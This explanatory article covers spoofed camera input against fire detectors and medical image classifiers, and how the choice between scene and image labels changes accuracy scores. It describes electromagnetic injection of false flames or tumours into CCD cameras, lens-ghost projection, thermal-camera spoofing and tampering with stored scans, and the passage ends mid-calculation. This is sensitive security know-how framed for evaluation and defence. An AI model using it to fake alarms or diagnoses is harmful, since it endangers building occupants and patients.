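# Spoofed camera input in fire detectors and medical image classifiers, and how accuracy scores can hide the damage

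## How fire detectors and pathology classifiers work and how they are scored

Spoofed camera input is an image that someone has deliberately altered, before a computer model receives it, so that it differs from the scene in front of the sensor. It matters most when the model's output triggers an action, such as a fire alarm or a pathologist's second look at a tissue sample. In laboratory tests, researchers have added false patterns to the picture inside the camera, causing models to report fires or tumours that were not there or miss ones that were. Researchers measure the harm by comparing a model's scores with and without the attack, so the reader first needs to know what these models do with an ordinary picture and what the scores measure.

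Cameras appeal to fire engineers because they are cheap and many buildings already have them. In *Fire Detection Algorithm for Complex Warehouse Scenarios Based on YOLOv11n*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe warehouses where stacked goods and high shelving hide small flames from heat and smoke sensors, and where covering the whole floor would take a great many sensors. Outdoors, the ALERTCalifornia network monitors fire-prone land with more than 1,144 cameras, according to Dewi, Chernovita and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Early Fire and Smoke Detection with YOLOv12N via Histogram-Based Contrast Enhancement*.

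Most camera-based fire systems use an object detector, a model that draws rectangles ("boxes") around the things it finds and gives each one a class, such as "fire" or "smoke", and a score. Pathology systems more often use a classifier, which gives one answer for a whole picture, such as tumour or no tumour. Both are deep neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights. Developers feed the network images that people have labelled, compare its output with the labels, and adjust the weights to shrink the difference. The network's only input is a grid of pixel values, so anything that changes the pixels can change the answer.

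### From a picture to boxes

A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might hold an object, then classifies each region and refines its outline. A one-stage detector does all of this in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live video on modest hardware. Most fire detectors today belong to YOLO, a one-stage family that Joseph Redmon and colleagues introduced in *You Only Look Once* (2015).

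In that original design, the network divides the image into a grid and predicts a few boxes for each cell. It outputs five numbers for each box: the two coordinates of the centre, the width, the height and a confidence. The confidence reflects both how likely the box is to contain an object and how well the box fits it, and should be zero over empty background. Each cell also outputs a probability for each class, assuming an object is present. Multiplying a box's confidence by its cell's class probability gives the final score, so a box with confidence 0.8 in a cell with a fire probability of 0.9 gets a fire score of 0.72.

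Newer versions keep the same basic idea. In the usual layout, as Guan and colleagues describe it, a "backbone" extracts features from the image, a "neck" combines fine and coarse features, and a "head" outputs the boxes and classes. The detector that Dewi and colleagues used, YOLOv12N (N for nano, the smallest size, with 2.6 million weights), takes an image of 640 by 640 pixels and predicts on three grids at once, of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, for a total of 8,400 cells. The fine grid is for small flames and the coarse one for broad plumes of smoke. Small flames are still hard to detect because their traces fade each time the network shrinks the image. When Guan and colleagues gave a similar detector an extra prediction layer for small objects, the share of labelled flames that it found rose from 80.1% to 82.8%.

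The raw output therefore contains thousands of boxes, nearly all of them useless. Software first discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold, often 0.25. Several boxes usually remain around the same flame because neighbouring cells also respond to it. The standard way to remove these duplicates is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the highest-scoring box left.

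Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the second box is 50 pixels to the right instead, the IoU drops to 0.33. Dewi and colleagues set the limit for deletion at 0.45 and applied it separately to each class, so that a smoke box could not delete a fire box in the same place.

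Some recent detectors skip this clean-up. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained their network with two heads. The first lets several cells predict the same object, which gives the network more to learn from. The second produces a single box per object and is the only one used after training. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate paper on the same detector, cites a speed-up of about 43% on ordinary processors. Most detectors built from convolutional layers (small filters that slide over the image and respond to edges, colours and textures) still rely on suppression.

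### From boxes to an alarm

A fire detector draws boxes with confidence scores, but a fire station needs a yes or no for the whole image, so someone has to choose a rule for turning one into the other. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, compared three. The standard rule raises the alarm if the most confident box's score reaches a threshold. The "noisy-OR" rule lets weak boxes add up. It subtracts each of the three highest scores from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts the product from 1. The "area-gated" rule works like the standard one but ignores any box that covers less than 0.1% of the image, on the theory that tiny boxes are often noise.

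If a detector returns boxes with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and the alarm threshold is 0.5, the standard rule takes the highest score, 0.4, and no alarm sounds. Noisy-OR combines the same three scores into 1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.66, so the alarm sounds.

These rules all discard the positions of the boxes. If an image contains fire or smoke, any sufficiently confident box makes the alarm correct, regardless of the box's class or location. The rules also treat each image separately, though a real system receives video and could require agreement across several frames.

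### Tissue slides, patches and bags

In pathology, a scanner, in effect a microscope with a camera, digitises a thin stained slice of tissue on a glass slide. Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues (2025), in *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists*, call the resulting scans gigapixel images. A scan of 100,000 by 80,000 pixels, for instance, contains 8 billion pixels, nearly 20,000 times as many as the fire detector's input. An ordinary network cannot process that many at once, and shrinking the scan to fit would erase the cells that carry the diagnosis, so developers cut it into small square tiles, or patches. The example scan yields about 120,000 patches of 256 by 256 pixels, and software can discard the many that show only blank glass.

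Labelling then becomes the bottleneck, because training a classifier patch by patch would require a pathologist to outline every tumour region on every slide. Hospitals already have a written diagnosis for each whole slide, which records whether a tumour is present but not where. Multiple-instance learning (MIL) uses these diagnoses as labels. It treats each slide as a "bag" of patches and labels only the bag, which is positive if at least one patch is positive and negative otherwise. A slide with tumour cells in only one of its 5,000 patches is therefore a positive bag. During training, the network has to learn which patches are associated with the positive labels. Models differ in how they combine thousands of patch results into one slide result, a step called "pooling".

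Simpler classifiers label one patch or one microscope photograph at a time instead of a bag of patches. Zabihollahy and colleagues stress that neither type is accurate enough to replace pathologists, and that in most cases the classifier guides the doctor, who makes the final decision.

### Counting the errors

Every common score is calculated from the confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong answers. In a test with 1,000 images, 100 of which show a fire, a detector might raise the alarm on 80 of the fire images and 45 of the 900 images without fire.

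| | Fire in the image | No fire in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 true positives (TP) | 45 false positives (FP) |
| No alarm | 20 false negatives (FN) | 855 true negatives (TN) |

Six scores follow from these four numbers.

| Score | What it measures | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of alarms that were right | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| Recall | share of real fires that the detector reported | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
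| Miss rate | share of real fires that it did not report | FN / (TP + FN) | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False alarm rate | share of fire-free images that set off the alarm | FP / (FP + TN) | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Accuracy | share of all answers that were right | (TP + TN) / all | 935 / 1,000 = 93.5% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × P × R / (P + R) | 71% |

The 45 false alarms look mild as a false alarm rate, since they are only 5% of the fire-free images. They look serious when measured by precision, which is based on all alarms, because more than a third of the alarms were false. Accuracy is high mainly because most images contain no fire, and a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 90%. F1 uses a harmonic mean because an ordinary average overrates models whose precision and recall are far apart. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, the ordinary average is 55% and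 F1 is 18%.

Doctors call recall "sensitivity", and they use the term "specificity" for 1 minus the false alarm rate. The unit counted also depends on the task. A pathology study may count slides or patches, and the two can give quite different scores for the same model.

### Scoring the boxes

Papers on fire detectors usually count boxes. By convention, a predicted box is a true positive if it has the correct class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a hand-drawn box. Each hand-drawn box can be matched only once. Unmatched predicted boxes are false positives, and unmatched hand-drawn boxes are false negatives. There are no box-level true negatives, because nobody can count the boxes that a detector rightly did not draw. Box-level results are therefore reported as precision, recall and F1, without accuracy or a false alarm rate.

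Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it makes the detector find more fires but also draw more false boxes. Average precision (AP) summarises precision and recall across all thresholds in one number. *Detection Fire in Camera RGB-NIR* (2025), a study of fire detection in colour and near-infrared images, describes sorting all predicted boxes from most to least confident and recomputing precision and recall at each step down the list. AP is the area under the resulting curve. With two labelled fires and three predicted boxes, of which the first and third are correct, recall reaches 50% at 100% precision, then 100% at 67% precision, which gives an AP of about 0.83.

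Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes, here usually fire and smoke. The suffix gives the IoU at which a predicted box counts as correct. mAP@0.5 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP@0.5:0.95 is the average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so loosely placed boxes lower it more.

### What fire detectors score today

Much of the current work uses D-Fire, a public collection of 21,527 images that de Venâncio and colleagues released. It has 1,164 images with fire only, 5,867 with smoke only, 4,658 with both and 9,838 with neither. The standard test set has 4,306 images.

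Dewi and colleagues trained YOLOv12N on these images unaltered and on three versions with contrast increased to make thin smoke easier to see against haze. One method, contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation, stretches the contrast separately in small tiles and limits the stretching to avoid amplifying noise. It raised precision from 78.8% to 84.4%, recall from 73.0% to 78.5%, and mAP@0.5 from 80.1% to 86.7%. The other two methods did slightly worse than no enhancement. Even the best model found only 72.0% of the labelled flames, compared with 85.1% of the smoke.

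A gain of 6.6 points in mAP@0.5 is large for this field. In *DSF-YOLO*, Ren, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained their main models three times from different random starting points, and the score varied by only about 0.3 points. Different laboratories also get similar results when they use the same test images. For the small YOLO11 detector on D-Fire, Dewi, Guan and Ren, each with their colleagues, all measured an mAP@0.5 between 77% and 78%. Laboratories agree less on details such as whether smoke or fire is harder to detect. On D-Fire, Ren and colleagues found smoke harder, while Dewi and Sandireddy found fire harder.

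Scores change much more when the images change. FC-YOLO, the warehouse detector from Guan and colleagues, reached an mAP@0.5 of 90.1% on their own collection and 77.8% on D-Fire. Ren and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 91.9% to 80.6%. Two further papers from 2026 used other data: *A near-real-time UAV-based computer vision framework for fire and smoke detection*, which concerns drones, and *FireNet-D5*, which concerns indoor fires.

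| Detector | Images | Precision | Recall | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | D-Fire | 68.5% | 72.4% | 70% | Sandireddy |
| YOLOv5s | D-Fire | 67.8% | 78.1% | 73% | Sandireddy |
| YOLOv12N | D-Fire | 78.8% | 73.0% | 76% | Dewi and colleagues |
| YOLOv12N, enhanced contrast | D-Fire | 84.4% | 78.5% | 81% | Dewi and colleagues |
| FireNet-D5 | ISFire-4 (indoor) | 83.8% | 76.5% | 80% | *FireNet-D5* |
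| FC-YOLO | own flame collection | 91.8% | 84.7% | 88% | Guan and colleagues |
| YOLOv10n | drone study's data | 96.6% | 95.4% | 96% | *A near-real-time UAV-based computer vision framework for fire and smoke detection* |

The rows are only loosely comparable because authors choose different thresholds. Ren and colleagues, for example, state that they fix theirs at 0.25 instead of picking the value with the best F1. Despite the similar name, FireNet-D5 is a different model from FireNet, an older YOLOv3 detector that DeepQuest AI released with 502 images, 412 for training and 90 for validation. Researchers later targeted the older FireNet with injected images, which carry a false pattern added inside the camera.

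Box scores are also a poor measure of how well a detector raises alarms, because many box errors, such as a slightly misplaced box or a missed second flame, do not affect whether the alarm is raised. At a threshold of 0.25, Sandireddy's YOLOv8n had a box-level precision of 68.5% and a recall of 72.4%. At the same threshold, scored by image with the standard rule, it raised the alarm on 95.7% of the images with fire or smoke and on 2.4% of those without.

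The threshold matters a lot, and the same setting can give very different results on different models. At 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke, about twice the 8.4% that YOLOv5s missed. Sandireddy set the threshold from data by collecting images that contain fire or smoke, sorting their scores, and choosing the threshold so that only the tolerated share falls below it. With 199 such images and a target of 5%, that is the tenth-lowest score. The method met its targets on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.2% to 3.0% for the 5% target. Reducing misses to 1% raised false alarms to between 6.7% and 21.9%, because the detector drew no box at all on some images and no threshold could recover them. The average also hid weaker performance on smoke-only images, for which the alarm sounded only about 91% to 92% of the time. The guarantee holds only as long as new images resemble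 the ones used to set the threshold.

All these figures come from tests without spoofing, known as the clean condition. The images are photographs and video frames of what was in front of the lens, so a correct label for the picture is also correct for the scene. Developers try to make the tests hard. Guan and colleagues added sunsets, red lamps and reflections to their collection, and Sandireddy's false alarms came from forest fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp. These are all real things that look like fire or smoke. Dewi and colleagues write that motion blur, compression artefacts and abrupt changes of light still need systematic tests, and all three can happen by accident. A few D-Fire pictures, in which someone pasted artificial smoke onto a natural landscape, are the closest this work comes to false images, and Dewi and colleagues kept them out of the test set.

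## What spoofed input is, and what the right answer to a false image is

Someone added the artificial smoke in those D-Fire pictures by editing stored images. A picture can also be altered earlier, in the scene, on its way through the lens or inside the camera. Any of these changes counts as spoofed input if it is deliberate. Where the change happens affects how much skill it takes, who might notice it and which part of the system is at fault.

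### Where the falsehood enters

The simplest place to spoof the input is the scene in front of the camera. Someone holds up a photograph of flames or a screen playing a video of a fire. The camera works normally and records the paper or screen accurately, but the image gives the false impression of a burning room. This takes no technical skill, but it is easy to spot. Ren, Jiang and colleagues point out in *GhostShot*, a 2025 study of false patterns injected into cameras, that holding up a fake image or swapping the whole camera could expose the attacker at once, and that an abrupt change of picture may alert the people or software watching it.

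An attacker can also create a false image by projecting light into the camera. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) did this with a projector and lens flare. Bright light bounces between the glass elements of a lens and leaves faint shapes, called ghosts, elsewhere in the picture. If the light comes from a projector, a ghost can carry an image, which can then appear over an object without the projector standing in front of it. In one demonstration, a ghost of a stop sign made the object detector YOLOv3 report a stop sign where there was none. Success rates reached 100% at short range but fell sharply with distance, because the ghosts became too coarse to recognise.

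Thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, can also be spoofed. In *The Heat is On*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues tested three thermal camera models used in cars and drones. They used a heat lamp, whose radiation is invisible to drivers and pedestrians. Thermal cameras convert a wide range of temperatures into a limited number of grey levels, so a very hot object in a varied scene can leave a nearby pedestrian with too little contrast to detect. The cameras also recalibrate every few minutes, and a warm shape in view during recalibration can leave an imprint that appears as an obstacle minutes after the source has gone. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100% of trials and reported false obstacles in up to 91%.

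Electromagnetic interference enters later, after the sensor has turned light into electric charge but before the camera converts the electrical signal into numbers. The false pattern in the injected image therefore never existed as light. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, note that attacks with light often look suspicious, for instance because the picture suddenly becomes too bright, and that they need a clear line to the lens, which electromagnetic attacks do not.

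Finally, someone can change the image after the camera or scanner has captured it. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, did this to CT scans of lungs, which hospitals store on a central server. They trained one neural network to fill a small block cut out of a scan with cancerous tissue and another to fill it with healthy tissue. The software could add or remove a tumour in milliseconds. In a covert security test at a working hospital, they also intercepted and altered scans on the internal network. They blamed security policies that focused more on keeping records private than on keeping them unaltered.

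| Where the falsehood enters | Example | What is still accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Someone holds a photograph of flames up to the lens | The camera's record of the photograph |
| The light | A projector puts a stop sign into a lens ghost | The scene |
| The sensor's electronics | Interference adds a flame to the signal | The scene and the light reaching the lens |
| The stored file | Software adds a tumour to a lung scan | The patient's body and the scan as first made |

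### How interference reaches the pixel values

Any length of metal can pick up radio energy, including the cables and circuit tracks inside a camera. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the wiring between the sensor and the processor acts as an unintended antenna. If someone transmits a suitable signal nearby, it adds a small voltage to the one that represents the picture.

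In *SoK*, a review of more than 80 papers on deliberate interference, Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) give a general formula in which the voltage reaching the analogue-to-digital converter is the true voltage plus whatever remains of the attacker's signal after it passes through the air, the housing and the circuit. The converter turns this total into a number and cannot separate the two parts.

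For a camera, Köhler and colleagues express the brightness of a pixel as

Y = α (C_l + C_m)

where C_l is the charge that light produced, C_m is the charge that the interference added and α is the amplifier's gain. With a gain of 2, a true charge of 40 units gives a brightness of 80. If interference adds 30 units, the brightness becomes 140. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so a pixel that already stands at 250 can rise by only 5. Köhler and colleagues concluded that an attacker could only brighten pixels. Ren, Jiang and colleagues later showed that interference can darken them too, and that patterns can therefore stay visible in normal light as well as in the dark.

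The false values then pass through the camera's usual processing, which fills in missing colours and adjusts contrast but does not remove them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, call this surprising because the processing is designed to clean up sensor noise. Inspecting the pixels afterwards does not reliably reveal the interference either. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain, ordinary pixel values change all the time with lighting, movement and the texture of objects, so there is no fixed value to compare them with. Their detection method instead uses optically black pixels, which no light reaches.

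Regulators require most electronic devices to pass tests for electromagnetic compatibility, but those tests mainly guard against accidental interference from other equipment. Ren, Jiang and colleagues injected patterns into all 15 commercial CCD cameras they tried, in their original cases and with default settings. They worked at close range in a shielded chamber, and assumed that an attacker could learn the camera model and study a similar one beforehand. The result shows that the weakness is common in such cameras, but gives little idea of how often anyone could exploit it in a real building.

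### Why CCD sensors allow finer control than CMOS sensors

In a CCD sensor, all the pixels collect light at the same time. The sensor then passes their charges row by row to a single measuring unit, which amplifies and digitises them one after another. A CMOS sensor has a measuring unit in every pixel.

Köhler and colleagues give three reasons why the CCD design is more exposed. First, the charge travels a long way before it is measured, so interference has more places to get in. Second, the amplifier comes at the end of that path, so it magnifies the interference along with the picture. Third, the converter measures one pixel at a time, so interference at any given moment affects only that pixel, and a signal that varies over time becomes a pattern across the picture. Köhler and colleagues used this to put a readable conference banner into a frame, and Google's image-recognition service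 read its text correctly.

They ran the same kind of test on two CMOS cameras (a webcam and a surveillance camera) and could not inject anything. Ren, Jiang and colleagues also report no similar effect in CMOS cameras. But later researchers disrupted CMOS cameras by aiming at the cable instead of the sensor. The damage was coarser: noisy dots, stripes where whole rows of the picture were missing, and, in the work by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, translucent rainbow bands across the scene. These patterns do not look like a flame or a tumour, but they can make a detector miss objects in plain view.

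The risk depends on how widely the vulnerable CCD sensors are still used. According to Köhler and colleagues, CMOS sensors have almost entirely replaced them in phones, cars, shops and surveillance, but CCD sensors survive in microscopy, industrial inspection, astronomy and some military systems. Ren, Jiang and colleagues add that some commercial fire detection systems use them. A convincing false flame therefore threatens a minority of fire cameras. Microscope cameras, which supply pictures for pathology, are more likely to be vulnerable.

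### Creating attacks, hiding attacks and things that resemble them

In a creating attack, spoofed input makes the model report something that is absent from the scene, such as a fire in an empty warehouse. This produces false positives and raises the false alarm rate. A hiding attack makes the model miss something that is present, which produces false negatives and raises the miss rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also list altering, in which the model mistakes one object for another, and Man and colleagues give the example of turning a stop sign into a yield sign. Altering matters less for a classifier with only two answers, since any change from "tumour" to "no tumour" is a hiding attack.

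It usually takes more precision to create a false object in an image than to hide a real one. Ren, Jiang and colleagues needed an image of a fire or of cancerous tissue for their creating attacks, but used plain stripes for their hiding attacks. Coarse interference in a CMOS camera can still be dangerous because it can hide what is really there.

Adversarial examples are closely related to spoofed input. Man and colleagues define one as y = x + Δ, where x is the original image and Δ is a pattern that an attacker has calculated to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. The calculation often uses the model's own weights, and in the classic version the pattern is too faint for a person to notice. Such an image also differs from the scene, so the practical distinction is what a person sees in it. An injected flame looks like a flame, but an empty room with a faint adversarial pattern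 added still looks empty, even when the detector reports a fire. Man and colleagues combined the two methods when their projected ghosts were too coarse to be recognised otherwise.

Natural faults such as sensor noise, motion blur and compression damage also make the picture differ from the scene, but nobody intends them. They usually obscure the true content without adding false content, so they tend to weaken a detector rather than steer it. The picture alone does not always show whether a fault is natural or deliberate. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that ordinary hot objects can cause the same loss of contrast in thermal cameras as a lamp placed on purpose. A tester can tell the two apart only by creating the condition or investigating its cause.

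### Scene labels and image labels

All the usual scores depend on labels, and spoofed input makes it unclear what the label should be. The argument has four steps.

1. A score compares the model's output with a label. It contains no other information about the world.
2. A label can answer either of two questions. The scene label records whether there was a fire in front of the camera. The image label records whether the picture shows a fire.
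3. An injected flame is a flame in the picture but not in the scene. The image label is "fire" and the scene label is "no fire".
4. A detector that reports the flame is therefore right by the image label and wrong by the scene label.

A detector's accuracy under attack therefore can't be measured until someone chooses whether the labels should describe the image or the scene. The two agree on clean images, so fire detection papers seldom discuss the choice. Annotators draw boxes on pictures, and researchers treat the boxes as facts about the scene.

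The third step is the most open to dispute because it assumes that the injected pattern looks like a flame. If it is a shapeless orange smear that a person would not call fire, both labels are "no fire" and a detector that reports fire has made a mistake.

A tester might inject a convincing flame into each of 100 pictures without fire and find that the detector reports fire in 80 of them.

| | Scene labels | Image labels |
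|---|---|---|
| 80 pictures with an alarm | false positives | true positives |
| 20 pictures without an alarm | true negatives | false negatives |
| Accuracy | 20% | 80% |
| Precision | 0% | 100% |

The same outputs give an accuracy of 20% or 80%, depending on whether the labels describe the scene or the image. A less sensitive detector that reports only 40 of the injected flames would reach 60% by scene labels, three times the first detector's score, although it is worse at recognising fire.

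Ren, Jiang and colleagues scored fire detectors and a pathology classifier against what was in the real scene, and every score fell steeply. If they had used labels based on the spoofed image, a successful creating attack, which makes something appear that isn't in the scene, would have looked like good performance.

Hiding attacks are harder to label from the picture. If stripes completely cover a fire, the scene label is still "fire", but an annotator who sees only the picture might write "no fire" or "cannot tell". If the stripes are translucent, the fire remains visible and the two labels agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues labelled their captured images by hand, and their rainbow bands left most of the scene visible, so the choice between the two labels probably mattered little.

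### A television, a photograph and a swapped scan

What counts as "the scene" is partly a choice. Ren, Jiang and colleagues pointed their cameras at monitors displaying pictures, as did Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Taken literally, the scene in each test was a monitor, and no fire was ever present. Both teams treated the picture on the monitor as the scene, which is a sensible convention for a laboratory.

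In a living room the convention would be wrong. A television showing a forest fire is no reason to call the fire brigade, so the scene label is "no fire". The image label depends on how the annotator reads the question. The picture contains flames, but a person who can see the television's frame and the sofa in front of it would say that it does not show a fire in the room. On that reading both labels are "no fire", and the alarm is an ordinary error, like the one that the warm wall lamp caused in Sandireddy's tests. Developers could reduce such errors by training the detector on rooms with televisions. The input is spoofed only if someone put the television there to fool the camera.

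Someone could also hold a photograph of a real fire so close to the lens that it fills the picture, with no frame or sofa visible to show that it is a photograph. The image label is "fire" and the scene label is "no fire", as with an injected flame, but the camera is working properly and nobody has edited the photograph. A search for signs of editing or AI generation might therefore find nothing wrong. The picture is false because the fire it shows is not in the room, and that cannot always be determined from the pixels.

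A scan swapped in a hospital archive is a harder case still. Suppose someone exchanges the files of two patients, one with lung cancer and one without. Both scans are genuine, and a classifier that reads each of them correctly gives both patients the wrong diagnosis. A label based on what was in front of the camera, here the patient in the scanner, would still match the picture, so the swap would not affect any score. The scene label therefore has to describe the scene that people will take the picture to show, which means the patient named in the file or the room that the alarm covers.

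The correct label also has to describe the scene when the image was taken. Bhupathiraju and colleagues produced false obstacles that could appear minutes after someone had removed the heat source. The correct label for such an image is "no obstacle".

### Whether the fault lies with the model or the camera

A developer could reasonably object that the camera failed and the detector did its job. The detector was trained to find flames in pictures, and it found the one in this picture.

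Part of the objection is mathematically sound, because a detector that always gives the same output for the same pixels cannot tell a genuine picture of a fire from an injected picture that matches it exactly. It will be wrong about one of the two scenes, and more training on single pictures cannot change that. Real injected images match less closely. Köhler and colleagues found that their patterns were shifted and discoloured because they could not time the interference to match the camera's readout. But the closer attackers get to an exact match, the less evidence of the injection the picture itself contains. Scoring against scene labels can also favour the wrong detector, since the one that found only 40 of the 100 injected flames scored better than the one that found 80.

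People rely on the whole system. A fire crew responds when the alarm sounds, and a surgeon acts on the diagnosis, whichever component made the error. Security researchers usually take this view too. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the target includes the component that measures the signal and the software that acts on the measurements. An attack succeeds when it forces the system into an unsafe state, even if the algorithm in between works perfectly.

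Baydili, Tasci and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a medical review published in October 2026. They distinguish between misreading genuine evidence and reading manipulated evidence, and argue that both need testing. They also argue that studies of medical images should examine where the images came from as well as how accurately a model interprets them. They found very little direct evidence that fabricated medical images have harmed patients, so the case for such tests rests more on possible harm than on documented harm.

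The objection and the reply conflict only if a test has to use a single label. A tester can locate the fault by recording both an image label, for what the picture shows, and a scene label, for what was really there. If the detector's answer matches only the image label, the problem is probably the camera, the archive or a staged scene. If it matches neither label, that suggests a fault in the model. If it matches only the scene label, the detector missed an injected flame and might well miss a similar real one. The scene label should count most when deciding whether to connect a detector to a fire alarm, because a false alarm does the same harm whatever caused it.

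### What radiologists did with false scans and X-rays

Two studies of radiologists suggest that the doctor who makes the final diagnosis may not notice a false image.

Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists to diagnose 100 lung scans, 70 of which the researchers had altered with software. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and declared 94% of those with removed tumours healthy. After learning of the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. One likely reason for the gap is that a removed tumour leaves only normal-looking tissue, with nothing for a suspicious reader to examine. A leading screening model misdiagnosed all of the tampered cases.

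All of these are errors by the scene label, which describes the patient's body, but by the image label the radiologists read the scans with added tumours correctly 99% of the time.

The more recent study, by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues, appeared in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026. It involved 17 radiologists from six countries and 264 X-ray images, half of them generated by AI, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. Unlike the tampered lung scans, these false images were entirely synthetic and showed no actual patient.

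At first, the radiologists did not know the study's purpose. They rated the quality of 154 X-rays, 77 of them made with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave a diagnosis for each. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) spontaneously identified AI-generated X-rays as being present, according to the paper's abstract, which Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, gives the same count. The RSNA release's wording could be read as 41% of the images, and JUCM's short news item, *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, incorrectly describes the 41% as readers who recognised the false images as having poor technical quality. With only 17 radiologists, the figure is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs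 from about 22% to 64%.

Once they knew that some images were fake, the radiologists told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no measurable difference. On another set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them from a specialised image generator called RoentGen, the average was 70%. The study also tested four general-purpose AI models on the same task. GPT-4o scored 85% on images it had generated itself, GPT-5 scored 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. The study ran from April to August 2025, so newer generators could produce more convincing fakes and newer models could be better at detecting them.

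JUCM reports that diagnostic accuracy in the first stage was about 92% for real and false X-rays alike. That number needs some caution, since the same item misdescribes the 41% and the abstract gives no figure for diagnosis. If it is right, diagnoses of the false X-rays must have been scored against what the images appeared to show, because no patient had the fracture or lung disease in them. A hospital would score them differently if someone had slipped such images into its patients' files, which Tordjman warns that hackers could do. If every diagnosis based on a false X-ray counted as wrong, overall accuracy would fall from 92% to 46%.

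## The injection experiment on fire detectors and a pathology classifier

*GhostShot*, which Ren and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, is the fullest test of how injected images affect a fire detector's scores. They tested two fire detectors and one pathology classifier with and without false patterns in the camera's picture, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the scene's label. They also ran smaller trials on night scenes and on two microscopes.

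### The camera, the pictures and the models

The researchers pointed a CCD camera at a computer monitor showing a test picture, which served as the scene, and placed the interference source 7 cm from the camera. The camera recorded the picture with a false pattern mixed in, and the researchers ran a model on the recorded image.

All the published scores come from one camera. Ren and colleagues' measurements suggest that it was the easiest to attack of the 15 models they tried, though they call it representative. Interference could raise the brightness of its picture by 156 steps or lower it by 138 on a scale of 0 to 255, a larger shift in each direction than on any other camera. The most resistant camera, a digital model, shifted by only 41 steps up and 34 down, so an injected flame would be much fainter in its picture.

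For the fire test, they randomly chose 100 pictures with fire and 100 without from each of two public collections, D-Fire and one they call NASA 2018. According to *Eyes on the Environment* (2025), a study of AI methods for recognising fire and smoke, NASA 2018 came out of the 2018 NASA Space Apps Challenge, a public hackathon. It has 755 pictures in a fire folder and 244 in a non-fire folder. The fire folder includes pictures of heavy smoke, and the non-fire folder mostly shows forests, lakes, waterfalls and fog.

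Those folders are the only labels in the NASA collection, so a tester can score a detector's result for a whole image but not the boxes it draws. This fits the published results, which include accuracy, a score that requires true negatives. Ren and colleagues do not state the confidence threshold they used for the fire test, or how they turned a detector's boxes into one result per image.

Both fire detectors belong to the YOLO family. One is a YOLOv5 model from leilei's public code repository, *fire-smoke-detect-yolov4*, and the other is DeepQuest AI's FireNet. The researchers ran both on the same attacked pictures. They did not calculate the patterns from either model's weights, as makers of adversarial examples often do, so both detectors probably failed because of what the pictures appeared to show.

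In the attacked condition, the researchers used stripes to hide the fire in each of the 100 fire pictures and injected a fake fire into each of the 100 others. In one published example, a detector reported a real fire with a confidence of 0.78 before the hiding attack and nothing after it. In another, a detector reported a fire with a confidence of 0.77 after the researchers injected a fake one into a scene without fire.

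### What happened to the fire detectors

Each cell below gives the clean score first and the score under attack second.

| Pictures | Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA 2018 | YOLOv5 | 91% → 9% | 63% → 8% | 79% → 15% | 75% → 9% |
| NASA 2018 | FireNet | 94% → 11% | 58% → 9% | 77% → 18% | 72% → 10% |
| D-Fire | YOLOv5 | 96% → 14% | 68% → 11% | 83% → 21% | 80% → 12% |
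| D-Fire | FireNet | 93% → 5% | 65% → 4% | 80% → 17% | 76% → 5% |

Ren and colleagues published these scores without the counts behind them. Anyone can work the counts out, however, because each test had exactly 100 pictures with fire and 100 without. For YOLOv5 on the NASA pictures, in the clean condition, the steps are:

1. Recall was 63%, so the detector found 63 of the 100 fires and missed 37.
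2. Precision was 91%, so those 63 correct alarms made up 91% of all alarms. Dividing 63 by 0.91 gives about 69 alarms, of which 6 were false. The other 94 fire-free pictures are true negatives.
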